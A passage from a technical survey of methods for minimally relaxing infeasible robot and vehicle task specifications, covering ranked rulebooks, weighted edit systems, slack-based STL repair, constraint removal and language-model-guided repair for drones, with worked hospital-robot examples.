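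They ranked four rules in simulation. Staying off the pavement came first, and not crossing a solid centre line came second. Not driving on the wrong side and not crossing a dotted line shared third place. In one scenario, an early plan had levels of (0, 2, 48.1), meaning the car crossed the solid line twice. With more computing time, the program found a plan with one crossing and levels of (0, 1, 25.17). In another scenario, doubling the computing time from 60 to 120 seconds cut the third level from 28.3 to 1.6, but the trip took 215.8 units, compared with 88.3 for the shortest trip in that environment without any rules. They also ran the planner on a self-driving golf cart in Singapore, which overtook a stalled car at about 10 km/h and moved back into its lane.

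This design never relaxes the requirements that the car reach its destination and avoid obstacles. The program discards any move that would pass through an obstacle rather than assigning it a penalty.

### Ranks and sums

Comparing lists rank by rank gives a *lexicographic* order, like the order of words in a dictionary. The list with the smaller first entry is preferred, whatever the later entries are. A weighted sum behaves differently, as the hospital robot shows. Suppose the only way to n wards is through corridor C, and each ward is waiting for linen. The robot can either skip all the deliveries or cross C. Crossing C adds 100 points to the sum, and each missed delivery adds 20.

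| Wards beyond C | Cost of skipping them | Cost of crossing | Weighted sum | Ranking, with C first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | skip | skip |
| 4 | 80 | 100 | skip | skip |
| 6 | 120 | 100 | cross | skip |
| 50 | 1,000 | 100 | cross | skip |

Under the ranking, skipping has the list (0, n) and crossing has (1, 0). The first entries decide the comparison, so n has no effect. Raising the penalty for crossing to 10,000 only moves the switch to 501 wards.

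Weights can reproduce a ranking if the number of possible violations has a known limit. Tůmová and colleagues note that rewards of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on reproduce the ranking of a list of formulas, because each reward exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones. For 200 formulas, however, the largest reward would have 60 digits, and ordinary computer arithmetic would round away the smallest rewards when adding them to the largest. If the planner measures violations in seconds and trips can be any length, no fixed weights are large enough.

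A ranking has the opposite fault, because it allows any amount of harm at a lower rank to avoid a trivial violation at a higher one. Reyes Castro and colleagues therefore use weighted sums within a rank. Crossing the dotted line adds a penalty of 10, and each unit of time on the wrong side adds 1. When two obstacles were close together, their car stayed on the wrong side between them, for a total penalty of 84.1, because moving back and out again would have given 87.4.

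### When a violation saves travel

A sum can also include the cost of travel. Guo and Dimarogonas (2013) object in *Reconfiguration in Motion Planning of Single- and Multi-agent Systems* that a relaxed automaton usually permits several plans, some of which violate the original task more than others. They find the plan first and construct the relaxed specification from it.

Their planner combines any move on the map with any transition of the task automaton that some set of true propositions would permit. It then counts how many propositions would have to switch between true and false for the transition to be legal. If the task needs *a* and *b* to be true and only *a* is, the distance is 1. The cost of a move is

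travel cost + α × distance

where α is a number that the user chooses. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the cheapest path to an accepting state and the cheapest loop back to it. For several robots, or several parts of one task, a further weight on each distance expresses priority.

In one simulation, a robot collects goods around a building and has to meet a second robot at a collection point. Because of a misunderstanding, the second robot's task names a different unloading place. If the second robot makes the extra trip, both tasks are still possible and the robots travel 188 units in total. If they never meet, they travel 146 units, but the first robot's task has a distance of 2.

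At α = 100, the plan that skips the meeting totals 146 + 200 = 346, against 188 for the plan that includes it, so the robots meet. At α = 20, skipping the meeting totals 146 + 40 = 186, so they don't. The article gives α = 30 for the plan without the meeting, but its own totals put the switch at 21. Whichever value is right, a low α makes the planner break a task that the robots could have carried out in full, to save travel. Guo and Dimarogonas note that a large enough α prevents this, but a user would have to know how large. Reyes Castro and colleagues avoid the problem without any α by minimising the violation first and travel second.

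### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, rank everything, including the length of the route. They developed the method for the cars of nuTonomy, which belonged to the car-parts maker Aptiv. A *rule* is a function that assigns each possible course of events a number, which is 0 if the car complies and grows with the violation. For a speed limit, the number could be the time spent above it. For a collision with a person, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body, so that a car that can't avoid the collision at least brakes.

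A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a ranking that may leave some pairs of rules unordered. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If every rule has its own rank, this is the lexicographic order again. If some pairs are unordered, some outcomes are not comparable.

In one example, a car approaches an obstacle in its lane. The top rule is not to get stuck, and the bottom rule is to keep the route short. Between them are a rule to stay in lane and a rule to leave enough space around obstacles, and neither ranks above the other. The rulebook rules out stopping behind the obstacle, but it leaves open whether to pass close to the obstacle within the lane or leave the lane to go around it. Ranking one middle rule above the other settles the choice, and in tests the planned path changed accordingly.

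Censi and colleagues prove that three operations preserve every strict preference already in the rulebook: adding a ranking between two rules, merging rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, and adding a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore fix the highest-ranked rules and let manufacturers add the rest. The guarantee does not cover inserting a new rule higher up, which is a problem if someone discovers a new hazard after the car is on sale.

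The method never classifies a task as infeasible and always returns a plan. This suits a car that is about to crash, which can't decline the task and needs the least bad option. A hospital robot can usually stop and report that the task is impossible, and a planner that always returns a plan would prevent it from doing so.

Another of their tests shows that a strict ranking can lead to a harder collision. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead of a car, one in each lane, while the car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second and can't brake in time. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerves into the other lane, since the longer path gives it more room to brake and it hits that vehicle more slowly. If the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault above avoiding other collisions, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there at a higher speed,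 because it would be at fault, and the company liable, if it swerved and hit the other one.

nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen ranked groups. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes.

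### Changes the user writes in advance

Rewards and ranks indicate how much a requirement matters, but not what the robot should do instead. A user who would accept linen at desk D can express this in any of these methods only by rewriting the task. Kamale, Karyofylli and Vasile addressed this in 2021 with the *weighted finite-state edit system*, an automaton that lists the permitted changes and their penalties.

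Each transition of the edit system holds a pair of symbols, one for what the task asks for and one for what the robot does instead. There are four kinds of pair:

- An unchanged pair, with the same symbol twice, costs nothing.
- A substitution replaces one symbol with another.
- A deletion pairs a symbol with ε, the empty symbol, so the robot may leave that part out.
- An insertion does the reverse and adds something that the task did not ask for.

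The edit system is an automaton with its own states, so a rule can also replace a whole sequence. Any change not on the list is forbidden.

The planner combines the edit system with the task automaton to form a product called the *relaxed specification automaton*. Each state of the product records the robot's progress on the task and its position in the edit system. When the robot does the substitute, the task advances as though it had done the original, and the penalty is added to the total. Every path to an accepting state is one permitted version of the task, and the sum of its weights is the penalty for that version. This single graph contains every permitted version, including the original task, which has a penalty of zero.

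For the hospital robot with the closed routes, suppose that desk D is still 5 minutes from ward A. The nurse writes two rules that let the robot take the linen to D instead of B for a penalty of 8, or skip the linen for a penalty of 20. Once the medicine is at A, the product has three ways to finish: the robot reaches B with no penalty, reaches D with a penalty of 8, or stops where it is with a penalty of 20. Neither rule mentions corridor C, so it remains prohibited and the robot cannot reach B. If a penalty point counts as much as a minute of travel, going to D totals 8 + 5 = 13, which is less than 20, so the robot takes the linen there. If D were more than 12 minutes away, the robot would skip the linen.

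### A team of thirty robots

*Optimal Control Synthesis with Relaxed Global Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kamale and Vasile, 2024) applies edit systems to teams of identical robots that share one task. The method counts robots instead of tracking each one, because a graph of all joint positions would grow exponentially with the size of the team. For each pair of a move on the map and a transition of the relaxed specification automaton, an integer variable holds the number of robots making both at once. Linear constraints ensure that no robot appears or vanishes, that the whole team is at the same stage of the task, and that the task advances only when some robot is at each place it requires. A standard solver minimises travel plus λ times the penalties.

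This version allows only substitutions, and its formulas cannot contain "not". Kamale and Vasile suggest removing forbidden places from the map beforehand, which in effect makes avoiding them a hard constraint.

In Kamale and Vasile's main test, 30 robots take samples, monitor regions and upload data on a map of 20 places. The relaxed specification automaton has 44 states. With 7 minutes for the first stage, the task is feasible and the solver changes nothing. With 6 minutes, the robots can't finish taking samples at a site called SA1 in time, so the solver uses a rule that replaces SA1 with two other sites for a penalty of 5. The robots still pass through SA1 later on their way to other work. Another minute would make the original task feasible, but the edit system has no rule for extending a deadline, and Kamale and Vasile leave such extensions to future research.

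Their objective also multiplies each penalty by the number of robots in the team, including idle ones. Adding ten robots that do nothing therefore raises the penalty for the same substitution relative to travel and could change which substitution the solver picks. They do not discuss this side effect.

They compared run times with a simpler optimisation that allows no relaxation, using three robots. On four feasible tasks, the simpler optimisation took at most 0.02 seconds and theirs took between 0.8 and 14 seconds. On two infeasible tasks, the simpler one returned no plan, while theirs found a relaxed plan in about 30 seconds. In tests with up to 80 preferences, run time rose roughly in line with their number at first and then levelled off. It hardly changed as the team grew to 400 robots, but it grew exponentially with the number of atomic propositions, because the automaton's transitions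 range over sets of propositions.

### Errands in New York

The 2025 planner of Kamale and colleagues, the source of the supermarket example, handles one robot on a much larger map and allows deletions as well as substitutions. It searches with A\*, which first explores the states with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal. The estimate is the shortest distance to acceptance in the relaxed specification automaton, multiplied by a scaling factor γ. It takes milliseconds to prepare because it ignores the map. The planner also creates combined states only as it reaches them.

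A\* guarantees an optimal path only if the estimate is never too high. A larger γ speeds up the search but removes that guarantee. The table shows their results on New York's road network, which has 378,040 nodes, with the lowest γ they tried for each task. It compares them with a search that uses no estimate and always finds an optimal path.

| Task | Combined states | Without estimate | With estimate | Extra cost |
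|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three errands in order | 1.5 million | 8.3 s | 3.8 s | none |
| The same, with a substitution allowed | 4.5 million | 147 s | 114 s | none |
| A choice between two sets of errands | 13.6 million | 28 s | 10.8 s | none |
| The same, with substitutions allowed | 40.8 million | 234 s | 68 s | 0.1% |
| Seven errands, partly in order | 18.1 million | 237 s | 53 s | under 0.01% |
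| The same, with substitutions allowed | 54.4 million | 2,957 s | 521 s | 21% |

Without an estimate, allowing substitutions made the search 8 to 18 times slower. The estimate recovers much of that time, but the last row shows that it can also make the result clearly worse. On a small grid, the user had offered two replacements for a missing place, with penalties of 3 and 5. In one of two scenarios, the planner chose the replacement with the higher penalty, and the total cost was 16 above the optimum. In further tests, costs stayed within 1.5 times the optimum, but Kamale and colleagues have not proved that they always will. A user who has set the penalties carefully may therefore not get the alternative with the lowest cost.

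The planner has the same weakness that α caused for Guo and Dimarogonas. It can relax a feasible task, because the total it minimizes includes the length of the route as well as the penalties. Kamale and colleagues say that a feasible task will not be relaxed, since leaving it unchanged carries no penalty. But if going to the bakery shortens the trip by more than 5λ, the planner will send the robot there for bread even when the supermarket has plenty. In the New York tests, λ was 1, the penalties were 3 and 5, and the lowest totals ranged from about 22,700 to 81,800. The penalties therefore have almost no influence, and the planner will make a substitution that shortens the route by only a few units.

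### Who foresees and prices the changes

All these methods require someone to supply ranks or numbers before the robot sets out. With 10 goals on a map of 20 labelled places, there are 190 ways to replace a single goal with another place and far more ways to replace several, so nobody will write them all down. The numbers are also hard to choose, because a penalty has to be comparable with minutes or metres of travel, and the New York tests suggest that even specialists don't always check that it is.

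Ranking rules is easier than assigning them numerical weights. Ordering a dozen groups of rules is manageable, and rulebooks allow rules to be left unranked relative to each other where nobody has a firm view. But someone still has to decide the order. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not rank rules about safety and liability, and that national or global regulation should set that ranking after public debate. For less critical rules, they suggest learning some of the priorities from data. Both approaches may work for traffic, where millions of people drive by the same rules, but a single hospital ward has no regulator to rank its rules for handling linen and little data to learn from.

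Guo and Dimarogonas need no list of changes, since their distance assigns a value to every possible violation. These values are crude, though. In their simulation, the task formulas include staying out of regions with obstacles, and being in such a region adds as much to the distance as missing a pick-up. Their other idea, producing several plans, seems more useful because a user can compare a few plans without knowing what α means. They ran the planner with several values of α and of the priorities, obtained six different plans, and reported the travel costs and distances of three.

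*Human in the Loop Least Violating Robot Control Synthesis*, by Andersson and Dimarogonas, uses feedback from a person to determine which types of violation that person prefers. The user doesn't have to rate every possible violation in advance, but someone must be available while the robot is planning. Later systems try to infer such preferences from conversation.

An incomplete list of permitted changes at least fails predictably. If the nurse forgets to mention desk D, the edit system will not send the robot there, but it will not send the robot through the wet corridor either. The robot skips the linen if she has allowed that, and otherwise the planner reports that the task is infeasible. A general distance measure leaves no such gaps, so a planner using one can produce a plan that nobody thought of, including one that nobody would have allowed.

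## Extending deadlines and widening regions by optimisation, 2013 to 2025

Methods based on numerical optimisation can extend a deadline, which the edit system for the thirty robots cannot do. They treat the deadline as a variable and compute how much it has to change. The same technique works for the size of a region, a speed limit or any other threshold in an STL formula.

### From a formula to inequalities

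A planner can translate an STL task into a *mixed-integer program*, a list of linear inequalities over ordinary numbers and binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1. The planner divides time into steps, and x_t is the robot's position at step t. Some of the inequalities describe how the robot moves. For example, if it drives at 30 metres a minute, x_t and the position one minute later can't be more than 30 metres apart.

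The other inequalities come from the formula. Each part φ of the formula gets a binary variable z_t for each step t, and z_t may equal 1 only if φ holds at that step. For a formula with "not" only in front of basic statements, the following inequalities ensure this:

- For a basic statement μ(x) ≥ 0, the inequality is μ(x_t) ≥ −M(1 − z_t), where M is a very large number. If z_t is 1, the statement has to hold. If z_t is 0, the inequality demands nothing.
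- For "φ and ψ", the variable may not exceed the variable of φ or that of ψ.
- For "φ or ψ", it may not exceed the sum of the two.
- For G[a,b] φ, it may not exceed any of the variables of φ from step t + a to step t + b.
- For F[a,b] φ, it may not exceed the sum of those variables.

A final constraint sets the variable of the whole formula to 1 at step 0. With steps of one minute, the hospital robot's linen deadline becomes b₀ + b₁ + … + b₁₀ ≥ 1, where b_t can be 1 only if the robot is at ward B at minute t. A formula with 20 parts over 100 steps needs about 2,000 binary variables, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

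Ghosh and colleagues use a variant that computes the *robustness* of a formula, the margin by which it holds or fails. The robustness of "φ and ψ" is the smaller of the margins of φ and ψ, and binary variables mark which is smaller.

To find a plan, the solver fixes some binary variables and temporarily lets the others take fractional values. If this easier problem has no solution, the solver discards that branch of the search. Once it has discarded every branch, it reports that the program is infeasible. Apart from rounding errors, this proves that no plan exists under the model's time steps and simplified motion. That result alone doesn't help the user much, but many solvers can also return a minimal set of conflicting inequalities.

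### Adding slack to the conflict

Ghosh and colleagues start from that conflict. Their planner looks ahead over a short horizon, carries out the first step of its plan and then plans again. When the program has no solution, they repair the formula as follows:

1. Ask the solver for a minimal conflict among the inequalities.
2. Trace each inequality in the conflict back to the basic statement and the times it came from.
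3. Add a slack variable s ≥ 0 to every inequality that comes from those statements, so that f ≤ 0 becomes f − s ≤ 0. The inequalities for the robot's motion get no slack.
4. Minimise the weighted sum of the slack variables. If the program is still infeasible, return to step 1 and look for another conflict.
5. Rewrite the formula with the new numbers.

In step 5, the program either changes a threshold by the largest slack it needed at any time or shortens a time window to its longest stretch in which the statement needed no slack. Before the repair, the designer may set weights or exclude some statements from revision. A later drone system uses a language model to allocate the slack.

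The choice of what to repair matters in Ghosh and colleagues' first example, in which two cars approach a crossing. The cars must never both be within half a metre of the centre, and the controlled car has to accelerate at between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second squared. One repair shrinks this forbidden box by 0.26 metres on one side and 0.07 on another. A second repair lowers the minimum acceleration to 0.68, so that the controlled car can approach more slowly. The program selects the first repair because its changes add up to 0.33, whereas the second changes the acceleration limit by 0.82. They conclude that the original box was "overly demanding". But the program treats the cars as points, and the box was the only requirement that kept them apart.

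Step 5 always places the new time window inside the old one. This relaxes an "always" requirement, which then has to hold for less time, but tightens an "eventually" requirement, because the robot has less time to do the job. Taken literally, the published steps therefore can't extend the linen deadline from 10 minutes to 13. A designer can get round this by treating the clock as a measured quantity and writing the deadline as a threshold on it, such as "the linen arrives when the clock shows at most 10". The threshold can then take slack.

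### What the guarantees cover

Ghosh and colleagues prove that their method is sound (the repaired formula is feasible and the repair is minimal) and complete (the method finds a minimal repair of the permitted type if one exists). Both theorems cover only changes to numbers, so the method can't drop the linen or send it to desk D. They also apply only to a single planning problem. The horizon in the crossing example is 10 steps of 0.2 seconds, and a repair that works for those 2 seconds may fail later in the drive.

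The proof of minimality assumes that the loop has collected every conflict, but the loop as printed stops as soon as the program becomes feasible, so the revision it finds may not be minimal. Suppose a speed limit makes both the medicine and the linen one minute late, so that it conflicts with each deadline separately. If the solver reports the conflict with the linen deadline first, only that deadline and the speed limit get slack variables. The program then becomes feasible by raising the speed limit, say by 5 units, and the loop stops. Extending both deadlines by one minute would have needed a total slack of only 2, but the medicine deadline never got a slack variable.

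Another mismatch is that step 4 adds up slack over all time steps, while the threshold rewritten in step 5 depends only on the largest slack. Exceeding a limit by 3 for one time step gives a total of 3, and exceeding it by 1 for ten time steps gives a total of 10. The program therefore selects the first, although the second needs a smaller change to the formula.

### Faster cars and slower switches

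In the first of two driving simulations, a car changing lanes on a busy road detected after 1.2 seconds that it would hit a car coming from behind. The program took 2 seconds to find a repair, which raised the acceleration limit from 1 to 3.5 and the speed limit from 1 to 1.54. In the second, a car turning left waited in the middle of a junction for oncoming traffic until its light turned red. The designers had excluded the traffic-light rules from revision, so the program raised the acceleration limit from 1 to 11.9 and the speed limit to 2.42, and the car turned before the oncoming traffic arrived.

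Whether these repairs are sensible depends on why the limits were set. If the acceleration limit was for passenger comfort, 3.5 might be acceptable in an emergency, but if it described what the engine can do, raising the number in the formula won't change the car's performance. The method does not revise the equations of motion, but in this case the designers had written the limits into the task, where the program could change them.

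The third case study, an aircraft's electrical system, produced a more useful result. If the right generator fails, the controller must restore power to an essential supply line within 100 milliseconds. Each switch may take up to 80 milliseconds, and the controller has to confirm that one switch is open before it closes another, so the line can be without power for 160 milliseconds. Because the delays vary, the program alternates between finding a control plan for the delays it has considered so far and finding delays that would defeat that plan. After 326 seconds, it proposed either assuming that every switch reacts within 40 milliseconds or allowing the line to be without power for 160 milliseconds. An engineer can compare the price of faster switches with the harm of a longer outage. The second repair lengthens an "eventually" window, and the article doesn't explain how the published steps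 produced it.

### Minutes against metres

A program that may change several kinds of limit has to add minutes to metres. Suppose the hospital robot drives at 30 metres a minute and may leave the linen anywhere within 10 metres of the cupboard at ward B. It reaches the edge of this region at minute 13 by the dry route, so at minute 10 it is 90 metres short, measured along that route. If the deadline moves by s minutes and the region grows by w metres, the task is feasible when

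30s + w ≥ 90

The program can extend the deadline by 3 minutes, widen the region by 90 metres, or combine smaller changes to both. With all weights set to 1, the choice depends on the units used for time and distance.

| How the program measures the change | 3 more minutes | 90 more metres | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes and metres | 3 | 90 | later deadline |
| Seconds and metres | 180 | 90 | wider region |
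| Minutes and kilometres | 3 | 0.09 | wider region |
| Fraction of the original limit | 0.3 | 9 | later deadline |

The hospital is the same in every row. Weights can correct for the units, but someone has to decide how many metres a minute is worth. The chosen revision changes when a minute is worth 30 metres, the distance the robot travels in that time. Dividing each change by the original limit removes the units, but an extra minute then counts for less on a long deadline than on a short one, and the division is undefined when the original limit is zero.

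The repair also depends on how the program adds up the changes. A weighted sum puts the whole change into one limit, except in a tie. Ghosh and colleagues mostly use such a sum because it tends to alter few constraints. If the program instead minimises (s/3)² + (w/90)², it splits the change evenly, and the robot leaves the linen 1.5 minutes late and 45 metres from where it should be. A nurse may prefer either of the repairs that change only one limit.

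So far the corridor rule has been a hard constraint. If it can take slack too, the program may measure a violation by how far the robot gets from the nearest edge while inside C. In a corridor 2 metres wide, that distance is never more than 1 metre, so driving through the wet corridor counts as a change of at most 1, which is less than either alternative in each of the first three rows.

The same thing happens in the crossing example. A change of 0.82 metres per second squared is only 0.08 in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. In those units, it is a smaller change to the formula than taking 0.33 metres off the forbidden box, so the minimal repair is to let the car hang back.

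Ghosh and colleagues show the effect of weights in another example. A car starts from rest and must keep its speed at 0.5 or more, on the assumption that a rival starts at 0.5 or more. The rival starts at 0.55. If changing the requirement carries the higher weight, the program raises the threshold in the assumption to 0.56. The assumption is then false, so the car no longer has to do anything. If changing the assumption carries the higher weight, the program lowers the required speed to −0.01, which a parked car satisfies. Ghosh and colleagues say they chose the permitted repairs to rule out vacuous changes, but both of these changes are vacuous. Changing the time window works better here, because the car then has to keep its speed at 0.5 or more only from 0.6 seconds onwards, which gives it time to accelerate.

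### Late errands and dropped errands

If only deadlines may change, every change is measured in minutes, so the problem of units disappears. *Time Window Temporal Logic* (Vasile, Aksaray and Belta, 2016) presents a logic designed for this purpose. Its formulas can express "stay at A for 3 time units within the window from 0 to 5, and after that stay at B for 2 units within the window from 4 to 9", where the second window is measured from the end of the first part. To relax such a formula, the program replaces the end b of each window with b + τ, using a separate τ for each window. A negative τ means that the robot finishes early. If one window lies inside another, extending the inner one may require extending the outer one too.

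The program builds a single automaton that accepts the task with any finite delays, so it doesn't have to try one set of delays after another. It also records which states mark the end of each errand. The size of the automaton doesn't depend on the length of the windows, so a deadline of 10,000 steps needs no more states than a deadline of 10. The program then combines the automaton with the map, as in the LTL methods, and searches for the path with the smallest delay. It never changes a place or drops an errand, so it can't help the hospital robot when builders have closed the dry route.

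Vasile and colleagues measure a plan's delay by its largest τ, while Kamale and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, add up the delays. The two measures can rank plans differently. Suppose a robot has four errands and can finish either one of them 4 minutes late or all four 3 minutes late. The second plan has the smaller maximum delay (3 minutes against 4), but the first has the smaller sum (4 minutes against 12). When only the largest delay counts, once one errand is unavoidably 3 minutes late, all the others can be 3 minutes late without increasing the measured delay.

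A sum of delays also has to count early arrivals as zero. The hospital robot brings the medicine 6 minutes early and the linen 3 minutes late. If earliness counted as negative delay, the total would be −3 minutes, even though the linen is late.

In *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022), Büyükkoçak and Aksaray use one metric for both delaying and dropping subtasks. The metric sums the relaxation of all the subtasks, and minimising it can either change a subtask's time window or remove the subtask entirely. The optimisation problem therefore still has a solution when no delay is long enough to make a subtask feasible.

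A common scale for late and dropped errands must set how many minutes of delay a dropped errand counts as. Suppose it counts as 10. The hospital robot then delivers the linen 3 minutes late rather than dropping it. But if that trip also makes three later errands 3 minutes late each, the delays total 12 minutes, and the minimal revision is to drop the linen. If only the largest delay counted, it would stay at 3 minutes however many errands were 3 minutes late, and the robot would never drop the linen to keep the others on time.

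These methods revise the task before the robot sets out. Büyükkoçak's doctoral thesis, *Advancing optimization-based planning and control of mobile robots under temporal logic specifications* (2024), also covers real-time planning for robots in changing surroundings. Büyükkoçak and Aksaray (2025) use minimal relaxation when planning during the mission in *Resilient Online Planning for Mobile Robots With Minimal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*.

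Revising a task halfway through is harder in some ways, because the robot has already lost some of its options. At minute 4, the hospital robot can still reach desk D by minute 9. If it heads for B and meets a locked door at minute 11, it can no longer reach D within the deadline. Small extensions can also add up. Five extensions of 2 minutes each double a 10-minute deadline, so the program should measure each change from the user's original deadline.

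### Which obstacles have to go

Hauser (2013), in *The Minimum Constraint Removal Problem with Three Robotics Applications*, looks for the fewest obstacles to remove so that a blocked robot can get from start to goal. An obstacle can be a chair or a region that the robot has been ordered to avoid. One of his three applications is producing excuses for failure that people can understand, similar to those of Göbelbecker and colleagues but based on geometry instead of facts.

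His planner samples positions at random and links them into a network, recording which obstacles each link passes through. It searches the network for the path that meets the fewest different obstacles, then adds more samples and searches again. The probability that it has found the optimum approaches 1 as it runs longer.

Each obstacle counts only once, like the deleted literals of Kim and colleagues, so an exact search has to store several sets of obstacles for each position. Krontiris and Bekris (2017), in *Tradeoffs in the Computation of Minimum Constraint Removal Paths for Manipulation Planning*, explain when the search can discard a set. If one path to a position meets obstacles 1 and 2, and another meets 1, 2 and 3, the second can never become the better choice, so its set can be discarded. If the second path meets only obstacle 3, the search has to keep both sets. They also save time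 by ignoring paths longer than a chosen multiple of the shortest path that disregards movable objects.

Hauser proved that the problem is NP-hard. *Improved Results for Minimum Constraint Removal* shows that it remains NP-hard on a flat map even when all the obstacles are rectangles aligned with the axes. In *Revisiting the Minimum Constraint Removal Problem in Mobile Robotics* (2023), Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto state that an algorithm can find the minimum in polynomial time if there are n obstacles without holes and fewer than (n + 1)/3 must be removed. Unless P = NP, this result must depend on some further condition, because adding enough irrelevant obstacles in a far corner would bring a hard problem under the limit without changing its answer.

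The same three researchers tested a new heuristic in *Graph-Based Heuristics for Minimum Constraint Removal in Cluttered Robot Motion Planning* (2026). The heuristic searches from the start and the goal at once and collects obstacles that both searches run into, until removing the collection would open a path. It then looks for a smaller set within that collection. They compared it with exact search and a greedy search that stores only the smallest set for each position. The table gives the number of obstacles removed and the search time for three of their six tests.

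| Test | Exact search | New heuristic | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular robot among triangles | 5 in 212 s | 5 in 62 s | 27 in 0.6 s |
| L-shaped robot on a larger map | 16 in 1,129 s | 21 in 272 s | 30 in 0.3 s |
| Robot arm in clutter | 2 in 904 s | 2 in 27 s | 7 in 0.6 s |

Kim and colleagues' heuristic takes the same shortcut and did well on random graphs, but here greedy search sometimes removes more than five times as many obstacles as necessary. Krontiris and Bekris found that greedy search often matched the exact answer in their own robot-arm simulations, so its quality seems to depend heavily on the layout. A large obstacle covers many neighbouring positions, and once a path has removed it, the path can keep using that space. Random graphs probably offer fewer chances to do this.

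A poor answer also adds time later, because the robot has to plan how to grasp each object it clears away. For the robot arm, searching for the obstacles and planning the grasps together took 85 seconds with greedy search and 31 seconds with the new heuristic. Neither method determines where to put the objects, and Thomas and colleagues weight every removal equally, whether the obstacle is a chair or a wet floor.

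### Moving a boundary

Removing an obstacle is like deleting a constraint, while moving it a little is like adding slack. In *Minimum Constraint Displacement Motion Planning* (2013), Hauser minimises the total amount by which obstacles have to move. His planner picks small groups of obstacles and displacements that might improve on the best solution so far, then adjusts them locally. Its solutions approach the global optimum as it runs longer, and it solved problems with up to a hundred obstacles.

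*Locally Optimal Solutions to Constraint Displacement Problems via Path-Obstacle Overlaps* (2025) describes a two-stage method that first plans a path through the obstacles while minimising a cost, then pushes them aside until the path is clear. The result is only locally optimal, so a quite different path might need less pushing.

Removal and displacement treat physical objects and drawn boundaries alike. Moving a chair that blocks the hospital robot by half a metre opens the way, but moving the edge of the wet area in corridor C by the same distance only changes the map, and the floor stays wet. The program would report the same displacement for both, so whoever reads the result has to know which obstacles are physical objects and which are boundaries marking a hazard.

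## Language models choose what to change, 2025 and 2026

Translating an instruction into a formula loses part of what the person said. Suppose one nurse tells the hospital robot to put the linen in the cupboard on ward B "in ten minutes or so", and another tells it to get the linen to ward B "before the round starts in ten minutes". A translator may turn both into F[0,10] b, and an optimiser with fixed weights would then repair both in the same way. But the first nurse would accept a later delivery, while the second might prefer to have the linen on time and a little way down the hall.

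Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, use a language model in the repair because they argue that slack-based methods assume the formula states exactly what the user wants. Those methods use penalties set in advance to determine which requirements to relax. The numerical change with the lowest penalty may then compromise the purpose of the task when the user would have been happy to wait. They add that a task may be infeasible only because the instruction was vague or the translation was wrong.

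The argument works best when the sentence contains a clue about priorities, and many sentences don't. "Reach the goal within 20 seconds," for example, doesn't indicate whether the time or the place matters more. A model then has to rely on what people usually want, which is also a kind of fixed cost, though an unwritten one.

### A choice between time and place

The system of Ping and colleagues takes spoken-style English instructions for a drone. A small language model translates them into STL, and a solver looks for a flight path by mixed-integer programming. If no path exists, the repair works as follows:

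1. The program finds a minimal conflict and traces it back to the formula, as Ghosh and colleagues did.
2. The program removes safety statements, such as those about obstacles and no-fly zones, from the list of candidates for repair.
3. For each remaining candidate, a language model receives the original instruction, the whole formula and a description of the conflict. The description gives the basic statement, its time span, the temporal operator above it and its role in the task.
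4. The model picks one of two answers: relax the time, or relax the predicate (the basic statement). It can't pick both, and it doesn't propose any numbers.
5. The program adds slack variables of the chosen kind, and the optimiser sets their size.
6. The program writes the new numbers into the formula, removes the slack variables and plans again. The final path therefore satisfies the revised formula exactly.

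The model can presumably still read the obstacle rules in the instruction and the formula, but it has no way to select them.

For the hospital robot, the model would choose whether to extend the linen deadline or relax the predicate by widening the delivery region. The optimiser would then add 3 minutes to the deadline or 90 metres to the region. This choice depends on how the model interprets the nurse's sentence, whereas with fixed weights it depended on the units. The weights matter again when two conflicts compete, because the optimiser adds up both kinds of slack.

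With only two possible answers, the model can't drop the linen, send it to desk D, or report a mistranslation. The translator produced exactly the right formula for 98.0% of 4,000 test sentences, leaving about 80 wrong. If a wrong formula caused a conflict, the repair model would receive both the sentence and the formula, but neither of its answers would correct the formula. This gap is odd because Ping and colleagues give mistranslation as one of their reasons for using a model.

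*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) deals with general constraint problems, not robots. When the solver finds a contradiction, the program shows the model a minimal conflict. The model can then correct a constraint that misstates the problem or leave everything unchanged, in which case the system reports that the problem is infeasible. The paper includes the second option because a model told only that the solver found no solution is likely to abandon "infeasible" as an answer, even when it is right.

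### Ten more seconds

Ping and colleagues demonstrate the repair on one simulated task. A drone in a flat area of 100 by 100 metres must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal region within 20 seconds. It can fly at up to 5 metres per second and accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. The obstacle lies directly between the start and the goal, and the drone can't fly around it in time. The system extends the deadline to 30 seconds and doesn't change the goal region or the obstacle rule.

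That repair is reasonable but is poor evidence of the model's judgement. Ping and colleagues treat the obstacle and the size and position of the goal region as safety-critical in this example. If the program withheld them for that reason, a later deadline was the only repair left and the model had nothing to choose. A fixed rule to extend deadlines first would have given the same result.

The extra 10 seconds may also be more than the drone needs. The optimisation minimises the slack together with control effort and rewards a larger safety margin, so the change may not be minimal, although Ping and colleagues say it is. If the penalty for lateness is low, the optimiser can extend a deadline further than necessary to get a gentler flight. Guo and Dimarogonas had the same difficulty with α.

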